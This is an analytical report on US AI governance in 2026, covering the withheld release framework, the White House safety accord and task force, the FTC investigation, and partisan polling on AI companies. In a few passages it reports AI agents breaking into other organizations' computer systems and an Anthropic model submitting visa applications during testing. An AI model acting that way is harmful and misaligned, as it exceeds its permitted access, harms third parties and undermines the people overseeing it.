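Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of presidential power, filed a Freedom of Information Act request in August and sued on September 1. It argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that officials were choosing, without congressional oversight, which companies could release products. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to hand over the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

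On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list the government provided.

- The framework itself is seven pages long. The government says it is exempt for reasons that include national security.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated May 24, is the only record the government listed about its legal authority for the framework.
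- The other 28 records are emails and a letter telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government says these names come from confidential customer lists.

The oldest of these messages is from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited release and five weeks before the framework was finished. Officials were apparently approving customers before they had agreed on the rules for doing so. This supports Conner's claim that the system grew out of decisions about particular models.

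There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the NSA published which abilities worried it, it might show foreign governments what to build, and companies reasonably expect the government to protect their customer lists. But neither is a reason to keep the basic steps of the process from the public. Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen groups on the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework.

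A columnist for Semafor suggested that the government may have little to hide, because nobody has yet worked out how to test these models properly. Tech Policy Press argued that any threshold, public or classified, should only be a first screen. It said the government also needs to test for dangerous abilities, check for changes made after training and collect incident reports.

The public has also lost a source of information. Officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to stop publishing its model reviews while the government put the June order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo.

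### Why critics blamed the ties

Starting in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems. In the two weeks after the first disclosure, Trump talked about possible controls on the technology, but his staff promised little more than to keep monitoring events.

Rozen and Alper reported that critics found this inadequate and blamed the companies' influence. Steve Bannon complained of "too cozy a relationship" between the companies and officials in the White House and national security agencies. He is usually hostile to regulators, but he wanted at least a "rudimentary framework" for AI. Amy Kremer, who helped organize the Trump rally before the Capitol riot, accused the industry of building "a moat around the White House".

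Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, said Trump was "AWOL" because Trump thought the billionaires who own AI companies were on his side. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called the president "asleep at the wheel" and "too busy cashing in". The White House didn't respond to Reuters' request for comment. Sacks usually argues that rules would slow American companies in their race against China.

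Wyden's explanation is hard to reconcile with the government's decision in June to delay a product from a company whose president had given millions of dollars to Trump's super PAC. But the critics were right that the administration had no adequate response to the break-ins. The June order addresses what people might do with a model after its release, while many of the break-ins happened when companies were still testing their models. A review of a nearly finished product could come too late to help with those.

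### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that addresses the risks of the most advanced models. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. Its controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
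2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Internal staff, an outside auditor and a board committee check public companies' accounts in a similar way. But the law requires those audits, accountants have detailed standards to follow, and regulators can punish an auditor for bad work. The accord has none of these safeguards. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the auditor does not report to the government under any of the four layers.

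The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but gives no date or trigger for doing so. Participants disagreed about how much it had achieved. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu.

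Trump's accord, like Biden's voluntary commitments of 2023, includes outside testing and has no penalties. It is more specific than Biden's commitments about who inside a company is responsible for safety, but much weaker than the state laws on frontier models, which can lead to fines.

### The task force and its deadlines

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

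The White House AI task force took its first action after one of Anthropic's models submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

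On December 3 the task force's members met the six companies and agreed on the accord's first deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the deadlines.

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce how it plans to put its internal controls in place.
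- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum standards for those controls.
- Also by January 31, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review whether it is following the accord.

The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are minimum standards for them to check. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors, who may be reluctant to upset a client. Missing a deadline still carries no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). But the dates make the accord more useful, because outsiders can now see whether a company has broken a specific promise.

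Ferguson's role might also make the promises easier to enforce. The FTC can punish companies for deceiving consumers, and it has often treated a broken public promise, such as one in a privacy policy, as deception. It could try the same argument against a company that falsely claims to have independent safety audits, though it hasn't said that it would.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC is already investigating some of the companies that signed the accord. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation began that summer, and the FTC reportedly wanted documents about the companies' safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

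Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs its models.

The FTC's new investigation is a marked change from July 2025, when Trump's AI Action Plan recommended reviewing the agency's Biden-era investigations in case they held back AI. The FTC would have little reason to start a new one if it mainly served the industry. However, a subpoena isn't a finding that a company broke the law, and many investigations end without a penalty.

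### Capture or leverage?

The charge of regulatory capture assumes that the companies have power over the government. But the government may instead be using its power over the companies to get what it wants, and they might donate to the president because they are afraid of him. Both situations can produce close political ties, but companies that have captured the government should usually get what they ask for, while companies under government pressure should often have to accept things they dislike.

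Several facts are consistent with regulatory capture. Trump postponed his order after reported calls from technology leaders, and the new version gave the government a third as much time with each model. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, officials sent the draft framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. Smaller developers complained about not being shown the rules, Fortune (2026) reported. The accord also lets the largest companies write their own standards.

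The exemption for open models also looks like a favor to Nvidia, which supports such models. Its staff took part in the August meetings, and Jensen Huang had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). However, the administration had encouraged open models since 2025, so it may not have needed persuading. Consulting companies about a voluntary program is also normal, since the program can't work unless they join.

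The June controls and the delay of GPT-5.6 are much more consistent with the government seeking leverage over the companies. So are the FTC's demands, which it sent to both a company friendly with Trump and one that had quarreled with him. The secrecy also helps the government more than the companies, because a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't be sure it is safe to ignore a request.

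Other facts fit neither explanation. Any government would worry about a model that is unusually good at hacking, regardless of who had donated to the president. The administration was divided and improvising, which may explain why it issued a voluntary order and a compulsory directive within ten days of each other. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review models, which could explain why the public reports ended even if the companies applied no pressure. The lack of binding rules is partly Congress's responsibility, because only Congress can create a proper licensing system.

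Political ties therefore more plausibly affected how the administration regulated AI companies than whether it was willing to regulate them. It negotiated privately with a few large developers instead of making public rules that apply to everyone. Trump's general preference for making deals may explain that approach as much as anything the companies gave him.

The accord's deadlines could provide better evidence. If several companies miss them and the task force does nothing, that would support the critics who see regulatory capture. If the task force punishes Anthropic but excuses a friendlier company for the same failure, the better explanation would be that the administration uses safety rules to reward loyalty.

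## How have Republican and Democratic views of AI and its makers changed?

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, and less confident that the government could regulate it. By 2026 Democrats were more worried and less confident. Distrust of AI companies had also grown among Democrats and fallen among Republicans. Even so, most people in both parties thought the government should do more to regulate AI.

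Worry about AI, distrust of its makers and support for regulation don't always go together. Someone can enjoy using ChatGPT and still distrust OpenAI, or fear AI and still doubt that officials would regulate it well. Answers also depend on how pollsters word their questions. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when offered one, which leaves fewer with a positive view. In all five, more Americans were negative about AI than positive. The most reliable way to measure change is therefore to compare answers to the same question in different years.

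### Worry about AI

Since 2021, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% the next summer, and has hardly changed since. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults and found that 52% were more concerned than excited, while only 9% were more excited than concerned.

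Concern about AI changed much more within each party than among adults overall. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Two years earlier, the figures were 59% and 46%. Democrats' concern has grown steadily from 31% in 2021, while Republicans' concern rose between 2021 and 2023 and then fell. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned in both 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew (2025).

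Pew's published June 2026 results for this question aren't broken down by party, so they don't show whether the two parties are still level. Other pollsters found a clear difference in 2026, especially in how strongly people felt. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23 and found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI. Adding those who were "somewhat concerned" raises the figures to 89% and 78%. This narrows the gap from 21 points to 11, because half of Republicans chose the milder answer, compared with 40% of Democrats.

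In the Quinnipiac survey, 59% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. This 7-point gap was smaller than the 21-point gap on another question in the same survey, so the size of the partisan divide over AI depends on which question people are asked.

Republicans are more likely than Democrats to view AI favorably. In an April 2026 Fox News poll of voters, 53% of Republicans viewed AI favorably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavorably. In a poll for Axios that spring, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said they had become more positive about AI over the past year. Democrats as a group, however, have become more worried about AI since 2021.

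### Trust in companies and the government

Pew asked about confidence in AI companies and in the government in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and again in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the second survey, which had 5,119 respondents. The table shows the share of people with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
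|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% | Republicans 1 point higher |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% | Democrats 12 points higher |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% | Republicans 16 points higher |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% | Democrats 13 points higher |

Between 2024 and 2026, distrust of companies fell by 7 points among Republicans and rose by 6 among Democrats. The two parties are of similar size, so these changes almost cancel out and the total hardly moved. The average of the parties' figures was 59.5% in 2024 and 59% in 2026, very close to what Pew found for everyone.

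The change in views of the government was more than twice as large. Republicans' distrust fell by 9 points while Democrats' rose by 20, a swing of 29 points. Republicans had been 16 points more likely than Democrats to distrust the government, but Democrats became 13 points more likely than Republicans to do so. Overall distrust rose by only 5 points because the two changes partly offset each other.

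The partisan gap in 2026 is therefore a poor measure of how much opinion changed. Views of the government changed most, but the gap in distrust of it was slightly smaller in 2026 than in 2024. The gap in distrust of companies grew from almost nothing to 12 points, although both parties' views of companies changed less.

"The US government" meant Biden's administration in 2024 and Trump's in 2026, so people could change their answer about it without changing their opinion of regulation. The shift in answers about AI companies is much smaller but more surprising, because the leading companies were mostly the same in both years.

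The reversal on government may have happened soon after Trump took office. Pew asked a slightly different question in March 2025, and Anderson and Bishop reported that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats (54%) trusted the European Union to do so.

A survey without party figures could easily miss this kind of change. In January 2026, Fox News reported that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, and that this share had been largely consistent since 2023. If Fox's voters changed as Pew's respondents did, Republicans and Democrats could have nearly swapped levels of confidence with little effect on the overall figure.

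Although Republicans are more trusting than Democrats, most of them still had little or no confidence in either the companies or the government in Pew's 2026 survey. When Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represent respondents' interests, only 5% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats said yes. The parties differed mainly in how many people had an opinion, with 54% of Democrats saying no and 56% of Republicans saying they didn't know enough to answer.

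Republicans' trust may already have started to fall. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that 35% of Republicans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 41% a year earlier. That was the largest fall of any political group, though Republicans remained the most trusting. Gallup asked about businesses in general, not only AI developers. Its result is compatible with Pew's if Republicans became more trusting between 2024 and 2025 and then lost some of that trust.

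Neither party has convinced the public that it would handle AI better. In a September 2026 survey by the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research institute, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither (Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A New York Times/Siena poll that month gave Republicans a small advantage among voters (Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Leads this small can easily come from differences in who was polled or which answers were offered.

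### The reputations of OpenAI and Anthropic

Pew asked about AI companies as a group, but the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of well-known companies in America, rates them individually. Axios (2026) explains how the pollsters produced the latest scores.

1. In December 2025 they asked 6,226 people to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst. The 100 companies with the most mentions, good or bad, made the list.
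2. From February 13 to March 3, 2026, they surveyed another 18,523 people. Each person rated three companies that he or she was at least somewhat familiar with, on seven aspects of reputation.
3. A formula combined the ratings into one score for each company, using a sample of 325 people weighted to represent American adults.

OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's partisan gap in 2026 was 1 point. Anthropic ranked 15th for overall reputation and OpenAI ranked 68th. Axios reported that the partisan gap had also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said that all the AI companies except Anthropic had "shifted to the right".

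The 12-point gap between the parties could have come from Republicans growing to like OpenAI more, Democrats growing to like it less, or both. Pew's figures for AI companies in general suggest that both changes most likely happened.

Each company was also rated by only 325 of the 18,523 people in the sample. If about 40% of those raters belong to each party, each party's score for a company depends on roughly 130 people. OpenAI's 12-point gap is probably too big to be due to sampling error, but Anthropic's true gap could easily be a few points in either direction.

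The people who rated Anthropic may also be unusual, which is another reason to be cautious about its score. They had to be familiar with the company, and in Pew's February survey only 6% of adults said they used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Anthropic's raters therefore probably knew more about AI than OpenAI's raters did.

On February 27, four days before the survey ended, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Most respondents had probably given their ratings by then, so the 1-point gap shows little about how voters reacted to the ban.

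Harris also changed its formula in 2026, adding a measure of how relevant a company is to people's lives and dropping several others, including innovation and values. The new formula changed companies' overall scores by an average of only 0.1 points. It could have affected the partisan gap more, since Republicans and Democrats might disagree more about a company's relevance than about its innovation. But it is unlikely to explain an 11-point increase, especially since Pew found a similar shift using the same question in both years.

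### Support for regulation

Majorities of both parties think the government has done "too little" to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said so in a survey of 1,330 adult citizens from February 17 to March 20, 2026. Only 8% of all respondents said the government had done "too much".

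Quinnipiac found larger majorities in March, with 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans saying the government wasn't doing enough. Annenberg let people answer that the government had done about the right amount, while Quinnipiac asked only whether it was doing enough. Among all adults, the share who told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74%.

The partisan gap was much smaller when Fox News asked about the purpose of regulation. In a poll of 1,002 registered voters from May 15 to 18, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans thought protecting the public should take priority over promoting innovation (Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). People can agree with that goal and still disagree about which rules would achieve it. The question also doesn't mention any costs. When Fox asked about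 foreign policy, about 60% of Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about 60% of Republicans wanted the United States to act independently.

The gap was much larger when pollsters named politicians. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap is almost three times the gap on whether the government has done too little, but it was the smallest of any issue in the survey. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were about 75 points. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, called the relative lack of polarization on AI "particularly striking".

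Military AI divided the parties more than regulation did. In a Quinnipiac poll taken three weeks after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, 56% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats supported the military using AI to select targets. The gap was almost as wide on using AI for surveillance for security purposes, which 61% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats supported. Neither question mentioned Anthropic or the limits it wanted, so the answers don't measure support for its position. Someone could approve of AI helping to choose targets and still want a human to make the final decision.

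### National or state rules

Republican and Democratic voters both tend to prefer federal AI rules to state ones. Politico's May 2026 poll found that 59% of 2024 Trump voters wanted the federal government to set AI regulations, while 24% wanted to leave them to the states. Among Harris voters, the figures were 51% and 27%. In Annenberg's survey, 52% of all respondents wanted the federal government to take the lead.

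These results help the case for a national standard, but pollsters asked only who should make the rules. The answers don't show that voters want to override state laws before Congress passes a national law.

States also did better when pollsters offered more choices. In December 2025 Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, and 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The combined 35% for Congress and the president was still higher than the states' share, but by a much smaller margin than in Politico's poll. When Fox asked about each one separately in May 2026, 54% of voters said the industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of the states.

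### Divisions among Trump's voters

In Politico's poll, only 13% of Trump voters said the government should stay out of AI and let the market decide. About three-quarters wanted either strict regulations or broad principles that companies would work out for themselves. The second option is fairly close to what the White House proposed to Congress in March, so Trump voters who support regulation don't always oppose his policy.

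Dean Ball, lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best. He thought Americans wanted a moderate policy and didn't want to "shut the whole thing down".

Trump's voters were evenly divided on AI itself, with 42% saying its benefits outweighed its risks and 42% saying the opposite. Politico also compared the voters who identify with Trump's MAGA movement to those who don't.

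| View | MAGA Trump voters | Other Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 42% | 51% |
| The administration has done enough to ensure that the US leads the world in AI | 55% | 43% |
| Safe, well-regulated AI matters more, even if China develops AI faster | 42% | 54% |

Another 42% of MAGA voters preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. MAGA voters were evenly split on the administration's main argument against regulation, which most other Trump voters rejected.

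The best-known critics of AI companies on the right, such as Steve Bannon, come from the MAGA movement, but its ordinary supporters are friendlier to AI than other Republicans. In Fox's April poll, 57% of MAGA Republicans viewed AI favorably, compared with 53% of all Republicans. Bannon may still speak for the large minority of MAGA voters who do not view AI favorably.

### After the summer of 2026

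The partisan gap seems to have widened on at least one question, whether AI is developing too fast. This suggests that the news of AI agents' break-ins in the summer of 2026 did not alarm Republicans and Democrats equally.

From May 29 to June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov (2026). When AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question from September 24 to 28, the figures were 76% and 54%. The gap between the parties was 5 points in the first poll and 22 in the second. The overall share was almost identical in the two polls, at 65% and 64%, so the totals again did not reflect the change within the parties.

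Sampling error in AP-NORC's survey can't explain why its gap between the parties was so much larger than YouGov's 5 points. The margin of error was 4.7 points for Republicans and 4.3 for Democrats (AP-NORC, 2026). The margin for the gap is the square root of the sum of the two margins' squares, or about 6 points, so the gap in September was probably between 16 and 28 points.

But different pollsters asked the questions, which weakens the comparison. About 12% of people in YouGov's poll didn't choose any of the three speeds, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's did. If anything, this difference should have raised the share of Republicans saying "too fast" in September, but that share was 12 points lower. The pollsters also recruit people differently, and AP-NORC counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it. The gap probably widened, but perhaps by less than 17 points.

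The partisan gap in how strongly people worry about AI has changed less. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious" in a poll from September 18 to 21. That 24-point gap is close to the 21-point gap Quinnipiac found in March when it asked who was "very concerned". Because the two polls used different wording, the small increase is weak evidence that the gap grew.

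The parties still agreed in September on some of what the government should do about AI. According to Labow, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats told AP-NORC it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with countries such as China, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm. AP-NORC finished its interviews the day before Trump and the companies signed the White House accord, so the answers don't reflect reactions to it.

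Support for outside checks on the companies was especially broad. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The other 14% didn't support them or had no opinion. Even if that 14% were all Republicans, about half of Republicans must still have supported the standards, because Republicans make up nearly 30% of adults, not counting independents who lean Republican.

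## Did ties to Trump cause the partisan shift, and what have they cost the companies?

The companies' ties to Trump probably helped make Republicans friendlier to them and Democrats more hostile, but no study appears to have isolated that effect. Democrats were already growing more worried about AI before Trump returned to office, and Republicans trust the government more when their own party runs it. AI companies' measurable losses have been small so far, but Tesla's show how large they can get when a chief executive becomes a partisan figure and most of the company's customers support the other party.

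### Competing explanations

People often take cues from their party's leaders on subjects they know little about. Trump has repeatedly praised AI and appeared with AI executives, so if people took cues from him, Republicans should have become more favorable to AI companies and Democrats less so. Pew found both changes between 2024 and 2026. Trump's most loyal supporters should also be the most favorable to AI, and MAGA voters are slightly more favorable than other Republicans.

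Republicans have followed Trump much less on policy. He spent 2025 trying to override state AI laws, yet the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, found "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" to the idea in three surveys that year. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president but only 40% approved of his AI policy, with another 42% unsure. When asked to choose, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats put safety ahead of innovation.

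Many Republicans may not know Trump's position. In the same survey, 42% of them thought he put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first, and the rest didn't know. Voters can't follow a position they don't know about, and they can more easily notice that the president likes Sam Altman than what he wants Congress to do about state laws. This may be why opinions of the companies moved more than opinions about rules.

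The change of president explains the shift in trust in federal regulation better than the companies' ties to Trump do. If people mainly trust a government run by their own party, Republicans should have become more trusting than Democrats soon after the inauguration, and they did. That would probably have happened even if no AI executive had donated to Trump. But the change of president doesn't directly explain why people changed their minds about the companies.

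Democrats also worry more than Republicans about AI's effect on their jobs. In the Harris Poll's 2026 surveys, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages, according to Axios. ScienceBlog reported a wider gap among employed people, with 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans worried about losing work to AI. Fear of job losses could explain why Democrats' concern about AI has risen steadily since 2021, because AI kept improving under both Biden and Trump. But it can't explain why Republicans became less concerned after 2023.

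Age explains little of the partisan gap. Younger voters lean Democratic, and 42% of Generation Z expected AI to harm their prospects, compared with 33% of millennials and 37% to 39% of older generations. But if the percentage of Democrats who belong to Generation Z were 10 points higher than the percentage of Republicans who do, and the percentage who are millennials were 10 points lower, the resulting partisan gap would be only 0.9 points, compared with the actual 8.

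Data centers and energy bills don't easily explain the partisan shift either. Companies often build data centers in rural areas, where Republicans tend to do well, so local anger about noise, water and electricity prices should have hurt the industry's reputation among Republicans too.

These explanations overlap. A Democrat may worry more about losing her job to AI because she distrusts the people who control it. The Harris Poll (2026) attributed Democrats' growing skepticism largely to job losses and concentrated power, and Republicans' trust partly to the administration's embrace of AI. This interpretation is sensible, but the company rankings don't measure how much each cause contributed.

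Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, offer some evidence that worry about AI matters more than politics in shaping views on regulation. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. People who considered AI risky were more likely to support regulating it, while ideology and trust in government made no significant difference. However, only 2,012 respondents were American, and the survey didn't test how people react to parties or leaders.

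### What OpenAI and Anthropic can show

The best evidence that political ties affected the companies' reputations is the contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic. The Harris Poll found a 12-point gap between Republicans' and Democrats' views of OpenAI, but a 1-point gap for Anthropic. Fears about jobs alone should produce similar gaps, because the two companies sell similar products that raise similar fears. But OpenAI's president is a major Trump donor and its chief executive announced Stargate beside Trump, while Anthropic kept its distance.

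The comparison still covers only two companies, and Anthropic first entered the ranking in 2026, so there is no earlier score to show whether its partisan gap has always been small. The interviews also overlapped Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. If Republicans liked the company slightly more before the break and Democrats warmed to it afterward, combining the interviews could hide both shifts.

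OpenAI also differs from Anthropic in ways unrelated to Trump. Far more people use ChatGPT than Claude, and many of them think of OpenAI when they think of AI. A Democrat who dislikes the technology might give OpenAI a low score without knowing about any donation. Harris could test the effect of these ties more rigorously by checking whether the partisan gap grew most for the companies closest to Trump, after accounting for how strongly people associate each company with AI.

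### Experiments on political cues

The most direct test would be to tell a random half of participants about a company's ties to Trump and then ask everyone for their opinion of the company. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), studied whether people still find ChatGPT persuasive after reading that it favors the other party.

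They recruited 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change the participant's mind in a three-round conversation. Before it began, DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned people to four groups:

- One group saw no message.
- One read about bias in AI that didn't favor either party.
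- One read that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party's sources.
- One read a stronger version of that warning, with information about Altman's possible politics and a photo of him with an opposing politician. Democrats saw him with Trump, and Republicans saw him with the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no message, 0.93 points among those who saw the milder partisan warning, and 0.86 points among those who saw the stronger one. The stronger warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%).

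Most of that effect came from the claim about training data. Adding Altman's politics and the photo changed the result by only 0.07 points, which could easily be chance. The stronger warning also reduced general trust in chatbots, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation. The effects didn't differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats.

Among people who saw no message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. So Republicans' better opinion of OpenAI in the Harris Poll a few weeks later probably didn't come from thinking its chatbot was on their side.

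One photo is also much weaker than years of news coverage, so the small effect doesn't mean that ties to Trump are harmless to a company's reputation. The experiment didn't measure opinions of OpenAI or of regulation.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested political arguments about AI without mentioning any party. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, most of whom read a fictional politician's statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

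The statements reduced disagreement because they had more effect on people who had started out with the opposite view. If arguments about AI tend to do this, something else must have divided Democrats and Republicans, and knowing a speaker's party is an obvious possible cause. The experiment supports that explanation only indirectly, because it never revealed a speaker's party.

### Do voters think the ties are too close?

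In December 2025, Morning Consult surveyed 1,800 registered voters for the Tech Oversight Project, which released the results in January. Of those surveyed, 54% thought the Trump administration was too close to Big Tech, while 26% thought it wasn't. When asked who benefits most from the administration's AI policies, 49% chose Big Tech and 13% chose families or workers, according to Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties*.

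*The New Political Costs of AI and Data Centers Emerge* (2026), by the Tech Oversight Project, presented the results as a warning to politicians who side with Big Tech. The group campaigns against the companies in the poll. Morning Consult is an established pollster, but a sponsor can influence which questions it asks and which answers get attention.

The results may also reflect opinions of Trump more than of his ties to the industry, since someone who dislikes him will probably think he is too close to almost any industry. In a November 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of registered voters disapproved of his handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. Those figures nearly match Morning Consult's 54% and 26%.

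### Tesla and SpaceX

Elon Musk's companies are the clearest earlier example of brands losing public standing after their leader entered partisan politics. Their figures, like those for OpenAI and Anthropic, come from the Axios Harris Poll 100.

| Company | Rank in 2021 | Rank in 2024 | Rank in 2025 | Change in score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 8th | 63rd | 95th | Up 5.9 points |
| SpaceX | 5th | 86th | 86th | Up 5.3 points |

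Most of the damage to Tesla's reputation came before Musk's alliance with Trump. Tesla had already fallen 55 places by the spring of 2024, and Musk didn't endorse Trump until that July. People seemed to object more to the company than to its cars. Axios' *Tesla's once-stellar reputation is running out of juice* (2024) reported that Tesla ranked 32nd for its products and services but in the 70s or lower for character, trust and ethics. Musk had bought Twitter in October 2022, laid off much of its staff and loosened its rules on extremist posts.

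SpaceX's reputation score fell from 81.1 in 2021 to 66.4 in 2025, according to Newsmax's *Musk’s Tesla Brand Tumbles in Reputation Rankings* (2025). Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of the company differed by 28.7% in 2025, Axios (2025) reported. SpaceX and Tesla both recovered somewhat in 2026, according to Day's *WHAT THE DATA SAY*. Musk had left the government by then, so some of the harm may fade once a chief executive is less involved in politics.

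Sales data give a better idea of what partisanship can cost. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that without Musk's partisan activities, Tesla would have sold 1 million to 1.26 million more vehicles in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025. It sold about 1.5 million in that period.

They compared monthly vehicle registrations in counties with different shares of Democratic voters. Before Musk bought Twitter, Tesla sales were growing faster in Democratic counties. Monthly Tesla sales per 10,000 registered vehicles in a hypothetical all-Democratic county, relative to an all-Republican one, rose by about 0.15 each month before the purchase and fell by about 0.05 each month afterward. The lower estimate of lost sales assumes that the earlier trend would have continued.

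The higher estimate comes from comparing Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars. Sales of those other cars kept growing faster in Democratic counties, which helps rule out a general loss of interest in such cars among Democrats. Most buyers who avoided Tesla seem to have bought from its competitors, whose electric and hybrid sales rose by 17% to 22% as a result.

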